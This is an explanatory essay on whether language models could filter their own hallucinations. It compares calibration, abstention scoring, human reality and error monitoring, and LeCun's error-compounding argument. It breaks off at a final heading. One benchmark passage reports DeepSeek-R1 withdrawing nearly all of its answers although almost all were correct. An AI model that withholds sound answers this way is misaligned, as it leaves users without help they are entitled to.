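# Whether architectural changes could give language models a human-like filter for their own errors

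## What it means for a language model to filter its own outputs

Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Much of what they write is correct, but some of it is false and written just as fluently and confidently. Researchers call these falsehoods hallucinations. People have false memories and stray thoughts too, but they catch many of them before speaking, partly through what psychologists call reality monitoring, the ability to tell what they perceived from what they imagined. A filter, in a person or a machine, is any process that separates reliable outputs from unreliable ones and then withholds, marks or revises the unreliable ones. Researchers disagree about whether language models could have a good filter and whether it would require a different network design.

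In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to give a date only if it knew. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

### How an answer comes out

DeepSeek-V3 is an autoregressive model, as are most of the models behind chatbots. It writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the earlier ones. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, sets the procedure out as equations. In words, one turn of the loop goes like this:

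1. The software cuts the text so far into tokens and looks up a list of numbers for each.
2. The network passes these numbers through its layers. In every layer an operation called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into the current position. What comes out at the last position is the hidden state, typically several thousand numbers.
3. A final matrix turns the hidden state into one score for each token in the vocabulary, which usually has 50,000 to 100,000 entries.
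4. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Token i, with score z_i, gets exp(z_i/τ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. The temperature τ is a setting, and lower values concentrate the probability on the top scorers.
5. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and goes back to the start, until it draws a token that marks the end.

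In Krishnamurthy's toy example, the text so far is "The dog chased" and the vocabulary has three words. The model scores "cat" at 2.0, "ball" at 1.0 and "car" at 0.1. It converts these scores to probabilities of 66%, 24% and 10%, then uses them to draw the next word at random.

When a user asks a language model for Kalai's birthday, tokens that begin a date score highly because dates usually follow such questions. If the training text never gave his birthday, no particular date has much of an advantage, but sampling still picks one. Once the model has produced "15", it conditions the next step on that number and adds a month.

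The loop never has to compare the date with the world. Pretraining, the long first phase of training, does not supply the comparison either. It adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of whichever token came next in the training text, and as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, that text carries no true or false labels. Krishnamurthy's definition of a hallucination adds a verifier, such as a database or a human fact-checker, that scores each claim between 0 and 1. The verifier is part of the formula for the error rate but not part of the loop. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that an output is false only relative to some reference world, and a model that answers from memory has no access to that world while it writes.

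A language model could still check its own outputs. Some of the numbers in its hidden state may well correlate with how strongly the training text supports an answer. The model can also generate "I don't know" token by token, as easily as it generates a date.

Krishnamurthy also argues that an early mistake tends to persist, because later tokens depend on the text so far, errors included, and the layers exert no strong pull back towards the facts. This is an interpretation in a review article that cites other work in support but runs no experiment of its own. It also does not show that writing token by token is the root cause of the errors. Kalai and colleagues stress in their 2025 paper that their statistical account of hallucination does not depend on next-word prediction or on the transformer, today's standard network design. They note that human speakers also produce one word at a time.

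### Three places to put a filter

The architecture is the network's fixed design, meaning its parts and how information flows between them. A filter at this level might be a component that scores whole candidate answers before the model outputs any of them, or a generation procedure that can erase tokens and generate them again. In the birthday example, the network would draft "15 June", give it a low score and discard it.

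Training changes a model's weights but not its architecture. After pretraining, developers use post-training to turn a text predictor into an assistant, often by rewarding some responses over others. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose a scoring rule for tests that would serve as such a reward. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and "I don't know" earns t points, with t stated in the question. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right exceeds t. When t is zero, as in most benchmarks, a model does better on average by guessing a birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, than by saying "I don't know". When t is one half, the same guess has a much lower expected score than "I don't know".

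The system is everything around the network. It can look up the birthday and put the result into the prompt, a technique called retrieval. It can also ask the model the same question twice and abstain if the answers disagree. Kalai and colleagues tested this in the 2026 paper on four leading models, using the same model to judge whether its two answers agreed. This reduced the number of both errors and correct answers. It would have blocked both of DeepSeek-V3's answers, 3 July and 15 June, because they disagreed.

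The word "architecture" is used loosely in this area. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) combines an instruction to abstain with a gate around existing OpenAI models, and its subtitle calls the combination an "architecture", though the networks are unchanged. A model's behaviour can also wrongly suggest an architectural change. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and it returned 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which the company trained from the same base network to write out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and found one. Its apparent new ability to check itself came from training and from using more tokens on the answer.

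### What the filter has to do

Any filter needs a signal that tends to differ between right and wrong answers, and that signal must then govern the model's behaviour. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey, uses the psychological terms monitoring and control for these two parts. Together they make up metacognition, the ability to assess and regulate one's own thinking. The survey also finds no agreed definition of metacognition for language models, and many papers apply the term to any procedure in which a model rereads and revises its output.

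DeepSeek-V3 may have given the three dates because nothing inside the network distinguished an unknown birthday from a known one. Or the network may have made that distinction, but training had never given the distinction any influence over the words. The output alone does not show which happened, and most of the argument about filters is over which is usually the case.

Once a signal controls the output, the system can withhold the answer, hedge it or revise it. Revision is the most demanding because it requires information that can correct the answer. A model can fix its letter count for DEEPSEEK by checking the prompt again, but without a source to consult, a second attempt at Kalai's birthday only replaces one guess with another. Whether a hedged error is a hallucination depends on the definition. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias,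 2026) counts only confident errors as hallucinations, so "possibly 15 June, but I am not sure" would be a wrong guess but not a hallucination. That seems reasonable provided the hedge carries information, which it would not if the model hedged every answer.

### How good is the signal?

Calibration and discrimination are two properties of a confidence signal that are easy to confuse. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches results. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect.

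Yona and colleagues show the gap between the two with a model that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to everything. Take ten invented answers, six right and four wrong, and three models that rate them differently:

| Model | Confidence in the ten answers | Calibrated? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% for all ten | Yes | 0.50 |
| B | 80% for five (four right), 40% for five (two right) | Yes | 0.71 |
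| C | 99% for the six right, 98% for the four wrong | No | 1.00 |

Pairing each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives 24 pairs, and a tie counts as half. Model A gives both answers equal confidence in every pair, so it scores 12 out of 24. Model B gives the right answer higher confidence in 12 pairs, equal confidence in 10 and lower confidence in 2, so it scores 17. Model C gives the right answer higher confidence in all 24 pairs.

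Suppose a filter blocks every answer whose confidence falls below some cutoff. With model A, any cutoff either keeps all ten answers or blocks all ten, so the filter can't separate right answers from wrong ones despite the model's perfect calibration. With model B, a cutoff of 50% keeps five answers, four of them right, but blocks two other right answers. With model C, a cutoff of 98.5% keeps exactly the six right answers, even though its confidence figures are badly wrong as probabilities. A filter's success therefore depends on discrimination. Calibration helps with choosing the cutoff, since a rule such as "answer only above 75%" means little if the percentages are wrong.

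### How good is the result?

Abstention is declining to answer, for instance by writing "I don't know". Once a model can abstain, each question has three main outcomes (right, wrong and abstained), and a single percentage no longer describes performance. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right. Accuracy on attempted questions leaves the abstentions out. OpenAI published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and the last two rows below follow from them:

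| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right (accuracy) | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 46% | 24% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |

o4-mini was slightly more accurate but did far worse on every other measure, because it almost never abstained. *KGHaluBench* (2026) reports the same pattern. On this benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave sound answers to 38.8% of the questions, but Llama hallucinated on 30% and Gemma on 58.7%. The whole difference is due to Llama abstaining more often.

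*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) calls the last row of the table the hallucination rate, though its version also allows for partly correct answers. OpenAI uses the same term for the "Wrong" row, so two published hallucination rates may have different denominators and not be directly comparable.

By either formula, a model that always abstains has a hallucination rate of zero because it makes no claims. Such a model is useless, but some tests barely penalize it. Jackson and colleagues' main score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. They point out that always abstaining would have scored 0 and taken fourth place among the 36 models they tested. In the 2026 study by Kalai and colleagues, some runs deducted 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer, and in those runs always abstaining outscored all four leading models. One of the tests in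 *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* has 100 questions, and the correct response to every one is to abstain, so a program that printed only "ABSTAIN" would get full marks.

Scores have risen considerably since 2025. On the December 2026 board of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67, which together imply wrong answers to about 12% of the questions. It therefore gave a wrong answer to more than half of the 21% that it did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third lowest, 8%. Knowing many answers and withholding wrong ones are evidently separate skills, and a filter is worth having only if it withholds more wrong answers without losing many correct ones.

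### Three views of what is missing

One view holds that the architecture has to change because the generation loop commits to each token as it goes and has no component to judge the result. On this view, better training can only compensate for the missing component, not replace it. Supporting evidence includes work such as Krishnamurthy's description of errors that nothing corrects.

A second view is that models already have, or could easily acquire, information about when they are guessing, and that training hides it. Kalai and colleagues (2026) come closest to this view. They blame training objectives and scoring rules and reject the idea of an inherent deficiency. A stronger version is that networks encode whether a statement is true somewhere in their hidden states, and that researchers need better tools to read it out.

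The third view is that no internal filter can be good enough. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) supports this view by proving that models that predict text well must hallucinate at some minimum rate. Yona and colleagues conjecture that models cannot tell all their errors from what they know. Kalai and other co-authors have since argued that the minimum applies only to models that have had no training beyond pretraining. A lookup table that answers "I don't know" to any question outside the table never hallucinates, but it answers few questions.

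The three views make different predictions. If the hidden states carry no usable sign that "15 June" is a guess, the training view is hard to defend. If they carry a strong sign and ordinary post-training can make the model's wording reflect it, a new architecture would add little. The architectural view holds up only if networks of a different design make fewer confident errors than standard ones with comparable training and computing power. If every design reaches the same limit in telling its errors from its correct answers, the remaining errors have to be caught by checks outside the model.

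## How people filter their own thoughts, and how models compare

Whether a machine could have a human-like filter depends on what the human filter does and how well it works. Psychologists study several abilities that might make it up. People can tell what they perceived from what they imagined, which is called reality monitoring, and they can notice a slip, often within a fraction of a second. They can also say how sure they are of an answer, and sometimes whether they know it before they have recalled it. Brain damage can weaken one of these abilities and spare another, so there is probably no single self-checking mechanism for engineers to copy.

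### Memories carry no label

Someone who remembers locking the front door but wonders whether they only imagined it has a reality-monitoring problem. The psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye described this problem in 1981, and Johnson later broadened the idea into the source-monitoring framework. *The neural signature of reality‐monitoring*, a meta-analysis of brain-imaging studies, describes the framework as holding that memories have no label for their source, so people infer it from cues. Rich detail about sights, sounds and setting suggests that a memory came from perception, while more traces of mental effort suggest that it came from imagination.

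Such inferences can go wrong. In a 1978 experiment by Elizabeth Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns, students watched slides of a traffic accident that included either a stop sign or a yield sign, then answered a question that mentioned one of the two. When the question mentioned the sign they had seen, 75% later picked the right slide. When it mentioned the other sign, 41% did, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect. One explanation is that the students remembered the sign from the question and mistook it for the one in the slide.

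The missing label may result from an efficient design. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, compare several ways a brain could imagine things. A complete second copy of the perceptual system would prevent confusion between imagination and perception but would waste neural resources. A copy of just the image would be no use for prediction, because it would hold the current state of a scene but none of the rules for how the scene changes. The remaining option is to use the same system for seeing and imagining, and brain recordings suggest that people do this. Someone picturing a couch going through a doorway can then draw on what they have learned from watching objects turn, but their brain activity partly resembles that of someone looking at a real couch.

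No single cue reliably separates imagining from seeing. Imagined scenes tend to have less detail, but some are vivid. People usually imagine things on purpose, but some images come involuntarily, and deliberate attention also affects perception. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea therefore argue for a flexible process that weighs several cues. A language model has a similar problem, because it uses the same weights to recall a fact and to invent one.

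Dijkstra, von Rein and colleagues (2025) studied this confusion with a brain scanner in *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality*. According to Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality*, volunteers watched a screen of static while imagining stripes that sloped left or right. The screen contained faint stripes on half the trials, and the volunteers had to say whether stripes were there. When they imagined the same stripes they were looking for, they were more likely to report seeing them, even on trials with no stripes. Activity in a visual area called the fusiform gyrus predicted these reports. Both imagery and perception raised this activity, and the researchers think that another region, the anterior insula, compares the total with a threshold above which the stripes seem real.

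That would be a very simple filter, with one number and one cutoff. It usually works because seeing produces more activity than imagining, and it fails when a mental image is unusually strong or the cutoff is too low. The scans show only a correlation, and Dijkstra's group has yet to test whether stimulating the fusiform gyrus changes what people take to be real. People may also have little insight into these mistakes. *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality* (Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming, 2024) reports the finding in its title from a similar task with confidence ratings added.

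### Noticing a slip

Many errors don't involve memory. In the flanker task, people press a key for the middle letter of a row such as SHS and try to ignore the letters beside it. The review *Metacognition in human decision-making* reports that people under modest time pressure can get more than 20% of mismatched rows wrong. After an error, electrodes on the scalp detect a dip in voltage called the error-related negativity (ERN), which peaks about 50 milliseconds after the key press. A slower wave, the error positivity (Pe), follows at 200 to 500 milliseconds. *Understanding neural signals of post-decisional performance monitoring* reports that the Pe is larger when people are surer they made a mistake.

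In *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity*, Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025) had 33 volunteers do a version of this task and report after each key press whether it was right, wrong or uncertain. On a third of the trials, a mask covered the middle letter from the start, so the volunteers could not know the right key, but they knew that the key for the outer letters was always wrong. Twelve volunteers caught fewer than 40% of these errors, and the main results come from the other 21. With the middle letter visible, these 21 reported 85% of their errors and wrongly flagged only 0.5% of their correct responses. With the letter masked, they still reported 82% of the errors they could have detected, and these errors produced a Pe but no ERN.

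The ERN therefore seems to require a representation of the right answer for the brain to compare with the response. People can become aware of an error from other evidence, such as a rule that excludes their answer. Lesion evidence also suggests that the ERN and error awareness are distinct. *Impaired rapid error monitoring but intact error signaling* found that damage to part of the anterior cingulate cortex, the region that produces the ERN, impaired this fast signal but left patients able to report their errors.

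Comparing an output with the right answer could catch DeepSeek-V3's miscounted letters but not its invented birthdays, because the model doesn't know the real ones. The 85% detection rate is therefore a standard for slips and has little bearing on gaps in knowledge.

### Knowing what one knows

When people cannot recall an answer, they can still sense that it is in memory, which is called the feeling of knowing. Joseph Hart's 1965 experiments set the pattern for studying it. Hart asked people general-knowledge questions. For each one they could not answer, they predicted whether they would recognise the answer in a list, and then saw the list. They chose correctly more often when they had predicted that they would. *The neural basis of metacognitive ability* (Fleming and Dolan, 2012) reviews evidence that judgements made before an answer may depend more on the middle of the prefrontal cortex,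 and judgements made after it more on the sides.

It is easy to ask people how confident they are in an answer, but hard to score how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. AUROC, the usual measure of this discrimination, tends to rise when the task gets easier, even if the person's self-knowledge has not improved. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) describes the extreme case of someone who guesses at random between two options and cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, because the right ones are right only by chance.

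Fleming and Lau recommend a measure called meta-d′, which corrects for this. It builds on d′ ("d prime"), the standard measure of how well someone tells two things apart. Suppose the task is to say which of two circles, left or right, contains more dots. Then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often the person answers "left" when left is correct, and the false-alarm rate is how often they answer "left" when right is correct. The function z converts each rate into standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve. Someone who is right 66% of the time and favours neither side has a d′ of 0.41 − (−0.41), or 0.82.

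If a person's confidence made full use of the evidence behind their answers, their d′ would determine how well their confidence ratings could separate right answers from wrong ones. Meta-d′ is the d′ that would produce the separation actually observed if the person's confidence did make full use of that evidence. Metacognitive efficiency is meta-d′ divided by d′. A value of 1 is ideal, and 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence behind the answers was not reflected in the confidence ratings.

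*Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions* (Fleming, Ryu and colleagues, 2014) compared three groups on the dot task: seven patients with damage to the anterior prefrontal cortex, which lies behind the forehead, 11 patients with temporal lobe damage and 19 healthy people. Each person made 200 choices and rated their confidence in each from 1 to 6, while the software adjusted the difficulty to keep accuracy steady. In a second task, they memorised 50 words, then saw pairs of words and picked the one they had seen before from each pair.

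| | Prefrontal damage | Temporal lobe damage | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots: correct answers | 65.9% | 65.6% | 64.6% |
| Dots: efficiency | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Words: efficiency | 1.04 | 0.92 | 1.09 |

The prefrontal patients judged the dots as well as the other participants but were much worse at knowing when they had judged them correctly. Their confidence was roughly as informative as that of an ideal rater who gets 57% right, rather than 66%. Their self-knowledge was normal on the words. The study had only seven such patients, but the result suggests that people can do a task well without being good at monitoring their own accuracy, and that monitoring what one sees is partly separate from monitoring what one remembers. A language model might likewise be good at judging whether its arithmetic is correct but poor at judging whether its dates are.

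### The theory of a generator and a discriminator

People with some kinds of brain damage confabulate, which means they describe events that never happened without intending to deceive. When a language model gives a false birthday, the error is more like confabulation than like a perceptual hallucination.

*The Generative Adversarial Brain* (Gershman, 2019) offers a theory that could account for such failures. It draws on generative adversarial networks, a machine-learning design in which two networks train against each other. The generator produces simulated data. The discriminator receives real and simulated data and estimates the probability that each item is real. Training rewards the discriminator for accurate estimates and the generator for simulated data that the discriminator judges to be real.

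In Gershman's theory, the visual system acts as the generator and a mechanism in the prefrontal cortex acts as the discriminator, and people experience as real whatever the discriminator accepts. For example, people in a wallpapered bathroom seem to see the pattern sharply at the edge of their vision, where the eye picks up little detail. They do not seem to see it behind their heads, though they may be just as certain that it continues there. Strength of belief cannot explain this difference, but a discriminator could if it accepts simulations of the edge of vision and rejects simulations of what lies behind.

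The theory may also explain why some delusions seem to require two faults. People with Capgras delusion believe that an impostor has replaced someone they know, possibly because familiar faces no longer trigger the usual bodily response. Some patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex also lack that response but do not develop the delusion. On Gershman's account, a faulty generator produces the strange idea, but it becomes a delusion only if the discriminator is faulty too.

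Hakwan Lau, who co-wrote the paper on measuring metacognition, has a related theory of consciousness, in which people become aware of a perception when a higher-level process judges it to be accurate. *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence* (Nakamura and Lau, 2025) similarly interprets the stripes experiment as higher brain regions monitoring signals in the fusiform gyrus.

For a machine, this suggests adding a second component that has access to the writing network's internal activity and learns to tell well-founded content from invented content. The brain is weak evidence for such a design, though. Gershman calls the paper's discussion of psychology and neuroscience "rampantly speculative" and leaves open which learning rule could train the two networks in a brain. The theory also does not show that the discriminator must be separate. A single network might learn both jobs, and training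 could then supply the filter without architectural changes.

The theory's mathematics also implies that even the best possible discriminator cannot tell real data from perfectly simulated data. Suppose the discriminator sees equal amounts of both, and an item turns up with probability r in the real data and s in the simulated data. The best discriminator then gives the item a probability of r/(r + s) of being real. If the generator is perfect, r equals s for every item, so this probability is always one half. "15 June" looks just like a real birthday, so a discriminator that judged only the text would have almost no basis for a decision. It would need other evidence, such as a trace of how the network arrived at the date.

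### People and models on similar tests

*Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) reviews studies that gave people and language models the same confidence tasks. Citing a 2024 study by Cash and co-authors, it reports that both tend to be overconfident and that their confidence can be about equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones. Researchers have not agreed on how to interpret such results. Liu and colleagues list work by Cash among the studies that conclude models are still far from giving effective confidence judgements.

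Confidence may also arise in similar ways in people and models. The psychologist Asher Koriat proposed that people feel sure when the candidate answers that come to mind agree with one another. Engineers can similarly gauge a model's confidence by checking whether its repeated answers agree. Training with feedback can improve confidence judgements in both people and models, so the human filter also depends partly on training.

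Steyvers and Peters think human and model confidence differ mainly in what the confidence is about. Researchers usually attribute human confidence to a separate re-evaluation of the representations that produced the answer. Language models may not do this re-evaluation unless they are prompted to or their architecture includes it. Models are also worse than people at distinguishing a speaker's beliefs from their own when they interpret an uncertain statement, which looks like a failure of source monitoring.

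*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) adapts a test that psychologists use with people. Twenty models from early 2026 or earlier answered 452 questions in five areas and then chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer. The score is the withdrawal rate for wrong answers minus the rate for right ones, so a model that withdraws half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones scores 40 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average, 39 points, and seven other models scored at least 15. Five models, four of them versions of Gemini, kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew at least 91% of its answers in every area, although almost all of them were right.

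Cacioli describes the rankings for accuracy and self-monitoring as largely inverted. That seems too strong, because the paper also reports a correlation of 0.16 between the two, which is close to none. The self-monitoring scores of accurate models are also based on very few errors. Sonnet's most striking result, 93 points on the number questions, comes from 88 questions, of which it got two wrong. Without those questions, its average falls to 26 points, which is still good.

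For each of 72 further questions, the models first chose whether to answer directly, ask for a hint or decline, so this part of the battery roughly corresponds to the feeling of knowing. Sonnet answered directly 98.6% of the time, which Cacioli takes as a sign that models can monitor their answers afterwards without regulating themselves beforehand. The scoring could explain this more simply. A hint halved the credit for a right answer, so answering directly was the better choice whenever the chance of being right exceeded one half. Sonnet scored 91% on these questions, so it had little to gain from asking for a hint or declining. No people took the battery, so it gives no direct comparison between models and people.

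*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested both people and models, but not in the same way. Its benchmark has 544 questions that are meant to be easy for humans, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and each question had been failed by at least one earlier model. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. If a model got a question right five times out of six, the chance that four answers picked at random from those six were all right is one third. If it was right four times, the chance is one fifteenth. Multiplying these chances for the four questions in a family gives the chance of 16 right answers out of 16.

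The top five models answered correctly on 96% to 98% of single tries. On the stricter measure, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

This drop doesn't show that people are more consistent, because nobody gave people the repeated test. Four raters tried one question from each family, once, and got 90.8% right, below the top models' single-try scores. Even that figure is inflated, because the researchers kept only questions that at least three of the four had solved. Across all 315 candidate questions, human accuracy was 80.3%. If people's errors were independent, a 90.8% success rate would give them a 21% chance of getting 16 answers right in a row. The true figure is unknown but probably higher, because someone who can solve one question can usually solve its close variants.

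People and models differ in which questions they miss. Across 19 categories, human and model accuracy correlated at −0.64. People were least accurate on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models did poorly at counting objects and reading text in pictures. People also made things up, as when three of the four raters named a real treaty in answer to a question about an event that had never happened.

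The benchmark measures only errors, but some of its results suggest what a filter could catch. On average, about half of the models' shortfall on the stricter measure came from questions a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions it got right only some of the time. Checking whether repeated answers agree might flag the inconsistent failures but would miss a model that gave the same wrong answer every time. In 42 of 132 failures on simple text procedures, most of them by small models, the model worked out the right answer and then gave a different one. In those cases, the right answer was already available for comparison, as it is when a person's slip triggers an ERN.

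Kelly and colleagues also found doubts or alternatives in 39% of the failed cases for Anthropic's models, 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. They did not label correct responses in the same way, so it is unclear whether these hedges are more common when a model is wrong.

### Working as ours does, or only as well

A human-like filter could mean one that uses the same mechanism as ours or one that performs as well as ours. Copying the mechanism could have advantages. People have a lifetime's experience of other people's mistakes, so a model that errs in different places is harder to supervise. A filter that weighed several independent cues, as source monitoring does, might also handle unfamiliar questions better than one with a single cutoff.

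But people do not have a single mechanism for catching errors that models could copy. The volunteers in the masked-letter experiment caught about as many errors without an ERN as with one. Psychologists also judge metacognition in animals by behaviour. As Steyvers and Peters note, they credit rats with confidence in a choice when the rats wait longer for its reward. It would be odd to hold language models to a stricter standard by requiring them to work like a brain, especially since the dispute over architecture is about whether a new design would reduce confident errors.

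People catch some of their own errors much better than others. They catch 85% of slips, with about one false alarm in 200 correct responses, but are much worse at catching memories that a misleading question has distorted. When asked for a stranger's birthday, people may hardly need a filter, because usually no date comes to mind. A language model can always generate a next token, so it has to detect when its answer is a guess.

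## The view that the architecture has to change

The best-known advocate of a new architecture is Yann LeCun, who built the convolutional neural network, a design for recognising images, in the late 1980s and later spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist. In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), the slides for a lecture at Harvard, LeCun calls autoregressive language models "doomed". He argues that nobody can make them factual and that the fault is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". His most quoted reason is a short calculation about how errors add up.

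### How errors compound

Picture every possible answer to a question as a path through a branching tree, with one branch for each token the model could write next. Only some of the paths are correct answers. LeCun supposes that each new token has a probability e of taking the answer off all of these paths. The first token is safe with probability 1 − e. The second is safe with the same probability, so both are safe with probability (1 − e) × (1 − e). For an answer of n tokens,

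P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

However small e is, the chance of a correct answer shrinks towards zero as the answer gets longer. Miranda (2026) calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that it halves about every 0.69/e tokens, which is roughly 70 tokens when e is 1% and 700 when e is 0.1%. A 1,000-token answer, or about 750 words, has a 0.004% chance of being correct at the higher error rate and a 37% chance at the lower one.

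The algebra is correct, but the argument holds only if the probability e is the same for every token, errors are independent, and no later token can repair an earlier one. LeCun's 2024 slide does not state these conditions. According to the trade site PPC Land, by September 2025 LeCun had added the words "assuming independence of errors" and kept the conclusion.

A constant e is unrealistic. In "Adam Kalai was born on 15 June", nearly all the risk of error is in the day and month. Adding a polite closing sentence would make the answer longer but not much more likely to be wrong. In a second post, *Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026), Miranda cites a 2023 paper by Nouha Dziri and co-authors as evidence that models fail when a problem has many steps to combine, rather than when the text is long. LeCun's slide cites the same paper in support of the formula.

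The assumption that token errors are independent matters just as much. Suppose nine answers in ten contain no errors, and in the tenth every token has a 10% chance of being wrong. The average error rate is still 1%, but 90% of 1,000-token answers are error-free, compared with 0.004% if errors were independent.

### If the model can recover

The assumption that errors are permanent matters most for a filter. A model that writes out its reasoning can reach a wrong result, notice the mistake and correct it, so its chance of ending up right can rise as it writes more. Miranda suggests replacing the formula with a chain of two states, on track and off track, but does not work through an example.

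Take e = 1% again, and suppose that a model that has gone off track has a 20% chance of getting back on with each further token. Let p be the share of the time that the model is on track in the long run. Moves off the track and moves back onto it must then balance:

p × 0.01 = (1 − p) × 0.20

This gives p = 0.20/0.21, or about 95%. On average, the model stays on track for 100 tokens, then goes off track for about five. After about the first 20 tokens, the chance that the model is on track barely depends on the length of the text.

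Comparing this 95% with the 0.004% doesn't refute the argument, because the two figures measure different things. The 95% is the chance that the model is on track at one particular point, such as the last token. The 0.004% is the chance that a 1,000-token text never goes off track, which is the same in the two-state chain because a model can recover only after it has made an error.

If only the last line counts, as in a long calculation, the 95% is the relevant figure. In a biography every sentence counts, and a model that is on track 95% of the time still has nine or ten lapses in 1,000 tokens. Each may leave a false statement in the text unless the model goes back to mark or delete it. Neither figure describes a real model, since the error and recovery rates are only examples, and the long-run figure is very sensitive to the recovery rate:

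| Chance of recovery per token | On track in the long run (e = 1%) |
|---|---|
| 20% | 95% |
| 5% | 83% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 0% | 0% |

Models probably often recover from slips in arithmetic, because they can redo the sum, but probably rarely from invented facts, because they have no source to consult. LeCun is therefore claiming, in effect, that autoregressive models recover too rarely, and only experiments can settle whether he is right.

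Pretraining text gives a better reason than the formula to doubt that models can recover from their mistakes. The text mostly shows how people continue sensible passages. When a model makes a mistake that no person would make, it has few examples of what to do next, so one strange step may lead to another. Reinforcement learning weakens this argument, because the model trains on its own outputs, including the bad ones.

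Miranda concludes that the useful comparison is between autoregressive models with a verifier, which lets a system back up and try again, and those without one. Miranda also suspects that the large companies have used more data, more computing power and heavy post-training to lower the error rate e until models typically run without errors for longer than most users need. In 2022 a person had to supervise nearly every step of a model's work, but by 2026 long, multi-step tasks were routine, although the architecture had not fundamentally changed. Miranda acknowledges that this evidence is circumstantial. The same improvement could have come from models getting better at recovering from errors.

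### Objections that do not depend on the formula

LeCun also objects that an autoregressive model does a constant amount of computation for each token. It uses the same layers whether the next token completes a nursery rhyme or a proof. A model can do more computation on an answer by writing more tokens, which is how DeepSeek-R1 counted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, but the limit still affects a model that replies in one line.

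A more serious objection is that the generation loop has no step that evaluates the finished answer. An autoregressive model does give every answer a probability, the product of its token probabilities. But the loop does not use this probability to accept or reject the answer, and the probability reflects how likely the wording is, not whether the answer is true. An energy-based model instead scores each complete candidate with a single number, called its energy, which is lower for better candidates.

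Miranda explains why energy-based models are hard to build for text. An autoregressive model converts scores into probabilities one token at a time, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 it needs 500,000 scores for a ten-token answer. To compute probabilities for whole answers, an energy-based model would have to score all of the roughly 10^47 possible ten-token sequences. It doesn't have to do this to compare two candidates, because the total over all sequences is the same for both and cancels out. But it still has to find good candidates, and the most obvious way to train it requires the total.

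Judging whole answers would remove the commitment to each token, but it would not supply missing knowledge, such as Kalai's real birthday.

LeCun's remaining objection is that language models have no model of the world to check their sentences against. The slides compare the amount of data a language model and a child receive. A large model trains on about 2 × 10^13 bytes of text, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received about 20 million bytes a second through the optic nerves, or roughly 10^15 bytes in total, 50 times as much as the model. The gap depends heavily on the estimates. In the 2025 version that PPC Land describes, the child receives 1.1 × 10^14 bytes and the model 0.9 × 10^14, which are nearly equal.

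Counting bytes is a poor way to compare knowledge, because much of what the eye sees hardly changes from one moment to the next. The objection is stronger for some errors than for others. A model that had learned how objects behave might reject a story in which a glass falls upwards, but watching the world would not teach it a stranger's birthday.

### What LeCun would build instead

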